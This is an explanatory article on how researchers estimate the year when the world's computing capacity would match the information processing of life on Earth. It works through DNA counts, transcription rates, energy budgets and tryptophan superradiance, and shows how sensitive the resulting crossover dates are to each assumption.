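# Computing by Machines and by Life on Earth: How Crossover Dates Are Estimated and Why They Are Fragile

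## What is being compared, and how a crossover date is calculated

Living things constantly process information. A cell reads its DNA to build proteins, and a bacterium releases molecules that its neighbours detect. Since about 2015, several researchers have tried to estimate how much information all life on Earth (the biosphere) processes and compare the total with the capacity of the world's computers. The total for life is larger, but computing capacity has grown by a large percentage every year, so the researchers project that growth forward to find the crossover date, the year when computers would match life. Published estimates range from about a decade to more than 150 years away.

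The reasoning depends on life's total staying nearly constant. Martin Hilbert, who led an inventory of the world's information capacity, explained in USC Annenberg's *Ph.D. student calculates how much information is in the world* that nature's total is enormous but "remains fairly constant", while machine capacity grows exponentially. Life's total does change, but over geological time, too slowly to matter in a forecast of a century or two.

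### The formula

Suppose life performs B operations per second, all computers together perform C, and C doubles every d years. After T years the computers perform C × 2^(T/d) operations per second. Setting that equal to B and solving for T gives

T = d × log2(B/C)

The numbers in these estimates are so large that they are written as powers of ten. 10^21 is a 1 followed by 21 zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. The logarithm to base 2 of a number is how many times you must double 1 to reach it, so log2(8) is 3. In the formula, the logarithm converts the ratio between life and machines into a number of doublings, and multiplying by the doubling time d converts that number into years. A fixed doubling time means constant percentage growth, so doubling every two years is growth of about 41% a year.

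Suppose, using invented figures, that life performs 10^32 operations per second and computers perform 10^20, and that the computer total doubles every two years. Life then performs 10^12 times as many operations as computers. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about 1,000, and 10^12 is 1,000^4, so computers need about 40 doublings to catch up. That takes about 80 years, so a forecaster starting from 2026 would put the crossover in 2106.

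### How errors move the date

The logarithm reduces the effect of errors in B and C. A tenfold error in either one adds or removes log2(10), or about 3.3, doublings, which shifts the crossover date by 6.6 years at a two-year doubling time and 1.9 years at seven months. An error in d is not reduced, because d multiplies the whole answer.

| Change to the invented example | Doublings needed | Years to crossover |
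|---|---|---|
| None (d = 2 years) | 39.9 | 80 |
| B ten times larger | 43.2 | 86 |
| B a thousand times larger | 49.8 | 100 |
| d = 9 months | 39.9 | 30 |
| d = 7 months | 39.9 | 23 |
| d = 7 months, B a thousand times larger | 49.8 | 29 |

Changing d from two years to seven months makes the date about 56 years earlier. An error in B would have to be eight and a half orders of magnitude to move the date as far.

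Both doubling times are in real use. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, applies that rate to the world's total computing. The seven-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that fitted a trend to quarterly AI chip sales since 2022. It found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of six to eight months for the doubling time. In the invented example, that interval alone puts the crossover anywhere from 20 to 27 years away.

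Then the trend slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. The newer rate is a doubling every nine months, which is outside the earlier interval. A November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported similar growth in computing capacity, 2.6 times in a year. The earlier interval described how tightly a line fitted the past few years, so the slowdown does not contradict it. Treating that interval as the uncertainty about the next few decades is a different and much stronger claim.

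### Rates and running totals

So far B and C have been current rates, in operations per second. We can also compare the total number of operations that life and computers have ever performed. The two comparisons give very different crossover dates.

Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, give life's current rate as 10^33 to 10^35 operations per second and its total over about four billion years as 10^50 to 10^52 operations. If computing doubles steadily, half of everything computers have ever done falls within the latest doubling period, and their running total equals only about 1.4 doubling times of work at the current rate. With a two-year doubling time, that is just under three years of work, compared with four billion for life. Comparing totals instead of rates therefore widens the gap by a factor of about 1.4 billion and delays the crossover by about 30 doublings, or 61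 years.

Kurian's paper applies the crossover formula to running totals, 10^60 operations for life and 10^36 for computers, and gets 80 doublings, or about 160 years. The rates behind those totals, 10^41 operations per second for life and 10^28 for computers, would give 43 doublings, or about 86 years. Most of the difference arises because life has been computing for far longer than computers have. The rest, about two orders of magnitude, arises because Kurian uses an upper bound of 10^60 for life's total, whereas 10^41 operations per second sustained for the age of the Earth comes to roughly 10^58.

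The right comparison depends on the question. Comparing rates helps estimate when machines will process as much as life does at that moment. Totals are better suited to estimating how many more doublings computers would need before someone could rerun biological evolution on them, a problem that *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) discusses.

### Storage, communication and processing

Information can sit in one place, travel, or change. Those are storage, communication and processing, and the biosphere has a separate figure for each.

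Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, treat DNA as life's data storage and treat transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA, as its data processing. They estimate that life stores 5.3 × 10^37 DNA letters and could transcribe about 10^39 letters per second. Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, count only the signals that pass between microbes and estimate about 10^24 bits per second. They explain that transcription happens inside a cell, while their estimate covers communication between cells. The two rates differ by 15 orders of magnitude, or 50 doublings, but both could be correct.

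Machine capacity also divides into computing, communication and storage, which grow at different rates. In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Hilbert and López (2011) found that between 1986 and 2007 general-purpose computing grew 58% a year, two-way telecommunication 28% and storage 23%. At those rates, capacity doubles about every 18, 34 and 40 months, and forty doublings take 61, 112 and 134 years. *Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) compares bytes on disks with bytes in DNA, so its crossover date is for storage. Lingam and colleagues derive their date from internet traffic, so it is for communication, and neither date is a forecast of when computers will process more information than life does.

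### What counts as one operation

Computer processing is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) uses FLOP/s to ask what hardware would match a human brain.

A FLOP consists of smaller events, and their number varies. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that even a highly efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors to do one FLOP on 4-bit numbers. If the circuitry for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, as they assume for a simple design, a 16-bit multiplication needs 16 times as much circuitry as a 4-bit one. A smaller unit is the bit operation, a change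 to a single binary digit. Some estimates count one FLOP as about 100 bit operations, and at a two-year doubling time that conversion alone can shift a crossover date by about 13 years.

Computation by living things has no standard unit. Lloyd and Reilly define a "bio-op" as one molecular change with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. They define a computer's logical operation as the switching of a transistor, which is a reasonable counterpart. But they calculate their total for the world's computers, 10^20 to 10^22 operations per second, by multiplying the number of processors by the operations each one performs, and they equate it with about 10^21 FLOP/s. Counting transistor switches instead would raise the computer total by a factor of 30 to 3,000, even for the economical chip in Ho and colleagues' estimate. That would make a crossover 10 to 23 years earlier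 if the computer total doubles every two years.

*A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) contains a clearer example of the same problem. It divides humanity's entire energy supply by the energy used by one operation. The result is 3.2 × 10^25 operations per second if an operation is one performed by the supercomputer El Capitan, and 1.3 × 10^28 if it is the switching of a single logic gate. This change in what counts as an operation raises the total about 400-fold, enough to move a crossover date by 17 years.

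Energy also limits computation measured in any of these units. The Landauer limit is the least energy that must turn into heat when a computer erases one bit. It equals k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one watt can power at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per second. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is k × T without the ln 2.) The limit applies only to steps that lose information, such as an AND gate, whose two inputs can't always be recovered from its one output. A NOT gate has no such minimum because it loses no information. Modern logic gates use tens of thousands to tens of millions of times the Landauer limit each time they switch.

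### Capacity and use

A system's capacity is how much it could do if it were fully busy, and its use is how much it actually does. The two can differ greatly, especially for DNA.

The figure of 10^39 letters per second assumes that cells are reading all the DNA on Earth at once, at 30 letters per second. Landenmark and colleagues say they cannot reliably estimate the share that is actually being read. They cite about 25% of the potential genes in active *E. coli* bacteria at body temperature, and expect much less in the wild. The full rate is also physically impossible. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) puts the minimum energy at about 10^-19 joules per operation, so the biosphere would need 10^20 watts, roughly a thousand times the sunlight that the Earth's surface absorbs. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (2017)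 gives a much lower rate for the biosphere, 2.54 × 10^29 nucleotide operations per second. Part of the difference may arise because that paper analyzes how DNA is copied, not how it is read, but a gap of about ten orders of magnitude equals 32 doublings, or 64 years at one doubling every two years.

Counts of machines also mostly measure capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures chips in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. The peak rate comes from the specification sheet, and the count covers chips that makers have delivered, whether or not a data centre has switched them on. Comparing capacity with capacity is consistent, but for DNA it means comparing computers that exist with a reading speed that the planet could not power.

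### The five premises

A crossover date needs all of the following.

1. A value for B, with a stated operation. The figures above for life's processing run from about 10^29 to 10^41 per second, a spread of nearly 80 years at a two-year doubling time.

2. A value for C in the same unit. Kurian deliberately overestimates the world's computers at 10^28 operations per second, while Lloyd and Reilly put them at around 10^21. And no accepted exchange rate exists between a FLOP and the breaking of a chemical bond.

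3. A growth rate for the quantity that C measures. Epoch AI's figures describe AI chips. Anyone who applies them to a C that includes phones and laptops has to show that AI chips already dominate the total.

4. The persistence of that growth until the crossing. Forty doublings is a trillionfold increase, however long each one takes. Lingam and colleagues warn that sustained exponential growth may not be realistic, for technological, economic or ecological reasons, and Kurian notes that researchers still debate how long Moore's law can continue.

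5. A reason why the crossing matters. Gillings and colleagues offer one: they think digital information could bring about an evolutionary transition comparable to the arrival of DNA or of language. Kurian calls the crossing a "singularity" but defines it purely as the moment when two counts become equal. Equality of counts is weak evidence of anything by itself. By Lloyd and Reilly's reckoning, the world's computers have already drawn level with the cells of a single human being, and at most a few percent of that person's bio-ops take place in the brain.

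## Estimates from counting DNA

DNA is the easiest part of life's information to count because it is a sequence of chemical letters. There are four letters, A, C, G and T. A DNA molecule has two strands of them, matched so that A always faces T and C always faces G, and each matched pair is called a base pair. One letter determines its partner, so a base pair has four possible values and can store two bits. A genome is one full set of an organism's DNA, and genome size is the number of base pairs in that set, which is about 4.6 million in the bacterium *E. coli* and 3.2 billion in humans.

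Cells copy DNA in two ways. In replication, a cell copies its whole genome before it divides, so each daughter cell gets one. In transcription, it copies stretches of DNA into RNA, a related molecule that carries the instructions for building proteins. The enzyme RNA polymerase moves along the DNA and adds one letter of RNA for each base pair it passes. A cell replicates its genome once per division but transcribes parts of it continually, so the number of letters processed per second depends heavily on which kind of copying we count.

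### From cells to base pairs

Landenmark and colleagues estimated the amount of DNA on Earth by multiplying the number of cells in each group of organisms by the group's average genome size. For prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea, whose cells have no nucleus), they used a published count of 5 × 10^30 cells and a mean genome of 3.2 million base pairs, which gives 1.6 × 10^37 base pairs.

Nobody had counted the world's plant cells, so they started from plant mass. They averaged four published estimates, assuming where necessary that carbon is half of dry weight, which gives about 1,220 billion tonnes. Dividing by 2 × 10^-10 grams per cell gives 6.1 × 10^27 cells, and multiplying by a mean plant genome of 5.96 billion base pairs gives 3.6 × 10^37. (The paper prints a count of 2.4 × 10^28 plant cells, four times too many. That number matches the sum of the four mass estimates instead of their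 average. The DNA total uses the average, so the slip does not affect it.)

For animals, they also worked from mass, using the mass of a human cell. A second calculation, based on animal densities in different habitats, came within 15% of the first. For single-celled organisms with a nucleus, such as algae and amoebae, they extrapolated from samples taken in a few places, including an Austrian meadow, a Puerto Rican rainforest and a body of water in Bangladesh.

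| Group | Base pairs | Uncertainty | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 3.6 × 10^37 | ± 3.4 × 10^37 | 69% |
| Prokaryotes | 1.6 × 10^37 | ± 1.1 × 10^37 | 30% |
| Animals | 4.2 × 10^35 | ± 1.5 × 10^35 | 0.8% |
| Viruses | 4.0 × 10^35 | ± 3.4 × 10^35 | 0.8% |
| Single-celled organisms with a nucleus | 1.3 × 10^35 | ± 0.9 × 10^35 | 0.2% |
| Fungi | 1.7 × 10^33 | ± 3.4 × 10^33 | under 0.01% |
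| **Total** | **5.3 × 10^37** | **± 3.6 × 10^37** | |

This much DNA would weigh about 50 billion tonnes. At two bits per base pair, it stores roughly 10^38 bits. Gillings and colleagues compared a total of this kind with the world's digital storage.

Landenmark and colleagues call their total a lower bound. They counted one genome copy per cell in everything except animals, although the plants in their database average 2.9 copies and one known bacterium has about 120. They also left out fallen leaves, which might hold another 7 × 10^36 base pairs. Correcting these omissions could raise the total severalfold. However, the plant figure also depends on a cell mass that nobody measured in a plant, and if that mass is wrong, correcting it could lower the total by more.

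### Checks against water, soil and carbon

Landenmark and colleagues tested the result in three other ways. Natural waters contain about 10 micrograms of dissolved DNA per litre, which gives 1.4 × 10^37 base pairs for all the water on Earth. Soil contains about 10 micrograms of DNA per gram, which gives 1.1 × 10^37 for all soils. If DNA equals 3% of the mass of organic carbon, the Earth's 2,000 billion tonnes of organic carbon correspond to 5.9 × 10^37. All three estimates are within a factor of five of the main one.

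The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Dissolved DNA floats outside cells, and the main estimate deliberately excludes such DNA. *The biomass distribution on Earth* estimates in its appendix that the ocean contains 1.2 × 10^29 bacteria and archaea. At 3.2 million base pairs each, they hold 4 × 10^35 base pairs, about one thirty-sixth of the dissolved figure. The soil check applies a single concentration to enough soil to cover all land to a depth of about six metres.

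The carbon check is the most directly relevant to living things, but it uses too much carbon. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies and found about 550 billion tonnes of carbon in all living organisms, little more than a quarter of the 2,000 billion tonnes used in the check. Taking 3% of the lower figure gives 1.6 × 10^37 base pairs. Leaving out tree trunks and other stems, which have little DNA for their weight, reduces this to about 7 × 10^36.

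### How many living cells plants have

Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes of carbon in Bar-On and colleagues' census, with an uncertainty of only 1.2-fold. Landenmark and colleagues' average is equivalent to 612 billion tonnes, so the two estimates of plant mass are close. They differ on what that mass consists of. About 70% of it is stems and trunks, which are mostly wood, and wood is mainly cell walls. Leaves and roots hold only about 150 billion tonnes of carbon, according to the census appendix, and even roots contain a good deal of cell wall.

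A genome of 5.96 billion base pairs weighs about 6 picograms, and Landenmark and colleagues' plant cell weighs 200 picograms. If all plant mass were small living cells like this, DNA would make up 3% of the dry mass of the world's plants, including tree trunks. That is hard to believe because most of this mass is cell wall.

The cell mass is the weakest number in the calculation. Landenmark and colleagues multiplied the mass of a bacterium by 1,000, assuming that cells with a nucleus are ten times longer. This made their plant cell five times lighter than the human cell they used for animals. Juckett (2026), in *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life*, used 3 × 10^-8 grams, including water, to represent parenchyma cells, the main living cells in trees. Juckett also counted only 10% of plant carbon as cellular and arrived at about 10^25 plant cells, about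 600 times fewer than the 6.1 × 10^27 that Landenmark and colleagues used for their total. The paper's wider argument, that life's chemistry began before the Earth existed, is speculative, but the cell count is simple arithmetic on the 2018 census. The count may be too low, because Juckett used one large cell type to represent all plant cells, including those in leaves and root tips.

Estimates of the number of prokaryotes have fallen too. In *Bacteria and archaea on Earth and their abundance in biofilms*, Flemming and Wuertz estimate that most of the world's bacteria and archaea total 1.2 × 10^30 cells, about a quarter of the older estimate. The table below uses their estimate throughout, changes the assumptions about plants, and keeps Landenmark and colleagues' figures for everything else.

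| Plant carbon in living cells (billion tonnes) | Carbon per plant cell (grams) | Plant cells | Plant base pairs | Base pairs in all life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 612 | 1 × 10^-10 | 6.1 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^37 | 4.1 × 10^37 |
| 150 | 1 × 10^-10 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 8.9 × 10^36 | 1.4 × 10^37 |
| 150 | 4.5 × 10^-9 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^35 | 5.0 × 10^36 |
| 45 | 4.5 × 10^-9 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^34 | 4.9 × 10^36 |

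Excluding wood makes the total 4 to 11 times smaller than the published one. If plant cells are also assumed to be larger, prokaryotes hold almost 80% of the world's DNA and plants hold only a few percent. The number of prokaryotes then matters most, and Bar-On and colleagues give the mass of bacteria a tenfold uncertainty, mainly because few people have sampled deep aquifers.

All this matters little for a crossover date, because an elevenfold error shifts the date by only about seven years at a two-year doubling time. The total is also unlikely to change much while computers catch up. Land absorbed about 35 billion tonnes of carbon between 1992 and 2019, but Bar-On, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Recent gains in global terrestrial carbon stocks* that most of it went into nonliving stores.

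### Whether copies count as information

Landenmark and colleagues count every base pair on Earth as a separate piece of information, including copies. Nearly every cell in an oak tree carries the same genome, and the billions of bacteria in a colony grown from one cell also share a genome. Storing life's genetic sequences without the duplicates would take far less space.

If each distinct genome is counted only once, the total depends on the number of species. The Scientist's *Earth Home to 1 Trillion Microbial Species* reports an estimate of about 10^12 species of microbe. One genome of 3.2 million base pairs for each would come to 3.2 × 10^18 base pairs, or 0.8 × 10^18 bytes, which would fit on about 40,000 hard disks of 20 terabytes. That is almost 19 orders of magnitude less than Landenmark and colleagues' figure for prokaryotes. The species count is disputed. Louca, Mazel and colleagues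 (2019) object in *A census-based estimate of Earth's bacterial and archaeal diversity* that existing estimates rest entirely on theoretical models or on extrapolation from small and biased data sets. Counting one genome per species also ignores the differences between strains, but even a thousand distinct genomes per species would need only 40 million disks. By this count, computers overtook life's DNA storage some time ago.

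Landenmark and colleagues defend counting the copies. They argue that every organism interacts with its surroundings in its own way, so two clones with identical DNA both contribute to life's processing. They add that most species die out below some minimum population, so individuals with nearly the same genome help preserve the information. They compare the DNA of any truly redundant organism to a backup.

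The point about clones is sound for processing, since two computers running the same program on different data do twice the work of one, but it does not show that they store two programs. The argument from minimum populations explains why a species needs many individuals, but not why each cell in a single oak should count as new information. This matters because plants account for most of the DNA in the published total.

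Counting every copy of DNA is easier to justify when the comparison is with storage capacity. A disk has the same capacity whether it holds a unique manuscript or the millionth copy of a film. If the machine total includes every disk regardless of its contents, the biological total can include every base pair. The result compares physical storage, not knowledge or distinct information.

### One enzyme for every base pair

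Landenmark and colleagues get their processing speed by multiplying their DNA total by 30 letters per second, and they express it in nucleotide operations per second, or NOPS:

5.3 × 10^37 × 30 ≈ 1.6 × 10^39 NOPS

(The paper's abstract says only that the speed exceeds 10^24, and *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* cites the estimate at that value. The two numbers differ by a factor of 10^15, so it matters which one a later author picks up.)

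Thirty letters per second is the speed of one RNA polymerase, so multiplying it by the number of base pairs assumes that every base pair has its own enzyme, although a single enzyme covers several dozen base pairs. This is a more basic error than assuming that cells read all their DNA at once. A cell's transcription rate is the number of active enzymes multiplied by the speed of each, regardless of genome length.

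According to the entry *Number of core RNAP enzyme molecules in a growing cell* in BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, *E. coli* in a rich medium has about 2,000 RNA polymerase (RNAP) molecules per genome, a third of which are not attached to the DNA. That leaves about 1,300 attached to 4.6 million base pairs.

- With one enzyme per base pair, the bacterium would transcribe 4.6 million × 30 ≈ 140 million letters per second.
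- With 1,300 enzymes, it transcribes 1,300 × 30 ≈ 40,000 letters per second.

The published method therefore overstates the rate about 3,500-fold. Other measurements change the size of the overstatement but do not eliminate it. OpenWetWare, a wiki for biologists, lists a speed of 70 letters per second for *E. coli*, which would reduce the overstatement to about 1,500-fold. BioNumbers' *Actively transcribing RNAPs per cell* gives a range of 200 to 2,000 enzymes at work, and at 200 the overstatement grows to 23,000-fold.

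The loss is greater in organisms with large genomes. BioNumbers' *Number of nascent RNA chains per HeLa cell* reports about 90,000 active polymerases in each cell of HeLa, a human cancer cell line. An ordinary human cell has 6.4 billion base pairs, so there is roughly one polymerase for every 71,000 base pairs. For mouse cells, BioNumbers' *Numbers of engaged RNA Polymerase complexes* starts from a measured output of about 200 million RNA letters per minute per cell. Dividing that by the speed of a polymerase also gives about 90,000 polymerases per cell. With one polymerase per base pair, the mouse cells would have made nearly 50,000 times as much RNA as they did.

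Applying these densities to all the DNA in the original estimate gives a total of about 1.6 × 10^35 letters transcribed per second, four orders of magnitude below the published figure. If every prokaryote has one working enzyme per 3,500 base pairs, prokaryotes transcribe 1.4 × 10^35 letters per second. If plants, animals and other organisms with a nucleus have one per 71,000, they add 1.6 × 10^34. Prokaryotes account for about 90% of the total, although they hold only 30% of the DNA.

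That rate is still much too high, because it is based on every microbe on Earth growing as fast as *E. coli* in a laboratory. About 90% of bacterial mass is deep underground or below the sea floor, according to Bar-On and colleagues, and those populations take several months to thousands of years to replace themselves. Even this rate would take about a sixth of the sunlight that Earth's surface absorbs, by the same energy minimum that rules out the published figure.

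### Counting only new DNA

The astronomer Greg Laughlin avoided the problem by starting from growth. In a 2014 blog post, which he quotes in *the singularity* (2025), he asked how much DNA cells must copy to produce each year's new living matter.

1. Life produces about 10^18 grams of new biomass a year, including water.
2. A cell weighs about a nanogram, 10^-9 grams, so that is 10^27 new cells a year.
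3. Each division copies about a billion base pairs, for a total of 10^36 a year.
4. Copying one base pair is equivalent to about ten bit operations, which makes 10^37 bit operations a year.
5. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so life performs about 3 × 10^29 bit operations per second.

Laughlin also proposed a unit, the "oklo", equal to one bit operation per second for each gram of a system's mass. He took the name from the natural nuclear reactors that ran at Oklo, in Gabon, about two billion years ago. Dividing the rate of DNA copying by the Earth's mass, 6 × 10^27 grams, gives about 50 oklo. He put all artificial computing in 2025 at 0.001 oklo.

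Most of these round numbers are reasonable. Photosynthesis captures about 250 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Carbon is around 15% of a living cell's mass, so this would produce 1.7 × 10^18 grams of new cells if organisms burned none of it for energy. Since they burn a good deal, 10^18 grams is reasonable. The amount of DNA per gram is less certain. Laughlin's cell has 10^18 base pairs per gram. A plant cell of the size Juckett assumes has about a fifth of that, while a typical marine bacterium, which contains only 11 femtograms (1.1 × 10^-14 grams) of carbon, has about 40 times Laughlin's figure. If microbes make up a large part of each year's new growth, Laughlin's total is too low, perhaps by a factor of ten.

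The figure of ten bit operations per base pair is a convention, and it has already caused some confusion. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* reports 2.54 × 10^29 nucleotide operations per second and says that this agrees well with Laughlin's estimate. But Laughlin's 3 × 10^29 counts bit operations. Counted in base pairs, it is 3 × 10^28, about eight times lower than the paper's figure. That is still decent agreement given how rough the inputs are.

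### Transcription at realistic growth rates

Part of the gap between these replication rates and Landenmark and colleagues' figure is real, because growing cells transcribe roughly 30 to 90 letters of DNA for each letter they replicate. BioNumbers' *RNA polymerase molecules per cell* gives 1,500 polymerases for *E. coli* dividing every 100 minutes. If two-thirds of them are working, at 30 to 70 letters per second, the cell transcribes 180 to 420 million letters between divisions, or 40 to 90 times the length of its genome. The mouse cells divide every 12 to 14 hours and, at their measured output, transcribe about 30 times their DNA between divisions.

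Applying that ratio to the two replication estimates gives between 10^30 and 2 × 10^31 letters transcribed per second. This method misses cells that have stopped dividing but still transcribe. If each of Juckett's 10^25 living plant cells had 90,000 active polymerases, they would add about 3 × 10^31 letters per second. A total between 10^30 and 10^32 therefore seems most likely, which is seven to nine orders of magnitude below the published 1.6 × 10^39.

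| Estimate | What it counts | Letters per second | Shift in crossover date at a two-year doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landenmark and colleagues | Transcription, one enzyme per base pair | 1.6 × 10^39 | – |
| Same DNA, measured enzyme densities | Transcription, every cell growing as in a laboratory | 1.6 × 10^35 | 27 years earlier |
| Enzyme counts scaled to actual growth | Transcription | 10^30 to 10^32 | 48 to 61 years earlier |
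| *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* | Replication | 2.5 × 10^29 | 65 years earlier |
| Laughlin | Replication | 3 × 10^28 | 71 years earlier |

The amount of DNA on Earth is uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten, which corresponds to about seven years in the crossover date. Most of the remaining spread comes from uncertainty about how fast that DNA is transcribed. Field measurements would reduce this uncertainty, but Landenmark and colleagues point out that most studies of transcription take place in laboratories, with organisms chosen because they grow well there.

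Even a perfect count of DNA base pairs would leave out most of what a cell does with information. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* puts protein-building at about 2 × 10^30 amino acids per second, if all bacteria grow as slowly as the slowest known, and describes DNA copying and protein-building as only a fraction of a cell's computation. Cells also regulate their chemistry, sense nutrients and move towards them.

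## Estimates from energy budgets and the limits of physics

DNA copying is only one of thousands of processes in a cell, so two papers from 2025 tried to count more of life's information processing by starting from physics. Lloyd and Reilly, at MIT, divided the energy that life captures by the energy of one chemical change and got 10^33 to 10^35 operations per second. Kurian, who leads a quantum biology group at Howard University, multiplied the number of protein fibres in the world's complex cells by the speed at which those fibres might emit light and got about 10^41 operations per second. The estimates differ by six to eight orders of magnitude, which shifts a crossover date by 40 to 53 years if computing doubles every two years.

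### Dividing life's energy by the energy of a bond

Lloyd and Reilly's calculation runs as follows.

1. The Sun delivers about 1.7 × 10^17 watts to the Earth.
2. After reflection and absorption by the air, ground and ocean, 10^16 to 10^17 watts remain for living things.
3. Photosynthesis stores 1 to 3% of that as chemical energy, or roughly 10^14 to 10^15 watts.
4. Making or breaking a covalent bond, the strong kind that holds molecules together, involves 1 to 3 electronvolts. A hydrogen bond, which is weaker, involves about a tenth as much. (One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules.)
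5. Dividing the power by the energy of a bond gives 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second.
6. Life has existed for about 4 billion years, or 1.3 × 10^17 seconds, so the running total is 10^50 to 10^52 bio-ops.

The arithmetic is correct. At one electronvolt per bio-op, 10^14 watts supports 6 × 10^32 bio-ops per second, and at a tenth of an electronvolt, 10^15 watts supports 6 × 10^34. The assumed power is also about right. Storing a gram of carbon as sugar takes about 40 kilojoules, so the 250 billion tonnes that photosynthesis captures each year require about 3 × 10^14 watts. The running total assumes that life was always as productive as it is now, which overstates the early biosphere's productivity, but even a tenfold error there amounts to only 3.3 doublings.

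The step from energy to operations is weaker. For a human body, Lloyd and Reilly assume that only 1 to 10% of its 100 watts goes directly into bio-ops, because metabolism is inefficient. Their biosphere calculation omits this factor. Including it would lower the result to between 6 × 10^30 and 6 × 10^33.

The figure for humans also contains an error. At 0.1 to 1 electronvolt per bio-op, one to ten watts can power 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 bio-ops per second, but the paper gives 10^20 to 10^22, about 16 times more. The claim that one person's cells match all the world's computers, at around 10^21 operations per second, depends on the higher range, but the computers already exceed the whole corrected range.

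A deeper problem is that changing a bond can take less net energy than the bond itself holds. A reaction usually breaks some bonds and forms others, and the energy released in forming one helps to break the next. In liquid water, an extreme case, a hydrogen bond lasts roughly a trillionth of a second before heat breaks it and another forms, with no net use of energy. A human body contains about 10^27 water molecules, so its water alone undergoes around 10^39 bond changes per second, at least 10,000 times Lloyd and Reilly's figure for the entire biosphere.

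Lloyd and Reilly exclude this jostling by requiring that a bio-op have a biological function. The answer then depends on how many bond changes have a function. Nobody has counted those, so the estimate uses power divided by bond energy instead.

The energy budget sets a firmer ceiling on one kind of operation, the erasure of a bit. At the Landauer limit, 10^14 to 10^15 watts could power at most about 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^35 erasures per second. The top of Lloyd and Reilly's range is within a factor of four of that ceiling. If every bio-op erased one bit, life as a whole would have to use 6 to 60 times the Landauer limit per erasure.

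### How close protein-making comes to the Landauer limit

At least one process in the cell does run that efficiently. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, by Kempes, Wolpert and two colleagues, examines translation, in which a molecular machine called a ribosome reads an RNA copy of a gene and links amino acids into a protein.

A ribosome chooses each amino acid from 20 kinds. Any physical process needs at least k × T × ln 20, or 1.24 × 10^-20 joules, to pick one of 20 equally common items. The cell uses four molecules of ATP, its main energy carrier, for each amino acid. It uses two to attach the amino acid to a carrier molecule and two to join it to the chain. These four molecules supply 3.17 × 10^-19 joules, about 26 times the minimum.

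The ratio depends somewhat on what the minimum includes. Treating every amino acid in the cell as a distinguishable object raises the minimum by 60% and lowers the ratio to about 16. Other accounts round the ratio down further. *To Find Life in the Universe, Find the Computation*, an opinion article in Scientific American, puts translation within a factor of ten of the limit.

Other biological processes are less efficient than the ribosome. Copying DNA uses 12 ATP per letter, 165 times the minimum energy for choosing one of four letters. Kempes and colleagues cite estimates that synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum. Very small bacteria also lose much of the ribosome's advantage because most of their translation goes to replacing damaged proteins. The smallest cells use more than ten times as much energy per useful amino acid as the largest.

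The supercomputers in the paper used about 5 × 10^-13 joules per bit operation, nearly 200 million times the Landauer limit. Lloyd and Reilly are therefore right that cells use far less energy per operation than machines do for some of their information processing. But their total for the biosphere is right only if all of life's chemistry is about as efficient as the ribosome, and the figures for DNA copying and synapses make that doubtful.

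### Light from protein fibres

Kurian's estimate is based on tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits part of it. Microtubules, the hollow protein fibres that help a cell keep its shape and move its contents, contain tryptophan in a regular pattern. They are built from pairs of tubulin proteins, and each pair has eight tryptophans, so a microtubule one micrometre long contains about 13,000 tryptophans.

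Normally, a molecule that absorbs a photon (a particle of light) emits it independently of its neighbours. In superradiance, n molecules share one absorbed photon and emit it together, up to n times faster than one molecule could alone. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) attributes the speed-up to entanglement, a quantum correlation between the molecules. The same effect can also slow emission, which physicists call subradiance.

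The main experiment is in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues, 2024), which Kurian co-wrote. The team shone ultraviolet light on solutions of tubulin and microtubules from pig brains and measured the quantum yield, the fraction of absorbed photons that a sample re-emits. If excited molecules emit light at a rate Γ and lose energy in other ways at a rate L, the quantum yield is Γ/(Γ + L), so faster emission raises it.

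| Sample | Quantum yield, 280 nm light | Quantum yield, 295 nm light |
|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4% ± 1.1 | 11.4% ± 1.1 |
| Tubulin pairs | 10.6% ± 0.6 | 10.9% ± 1.3 |
| Microtubules | 17.6% ± 2.1 | 14.7% ± 1.6 |

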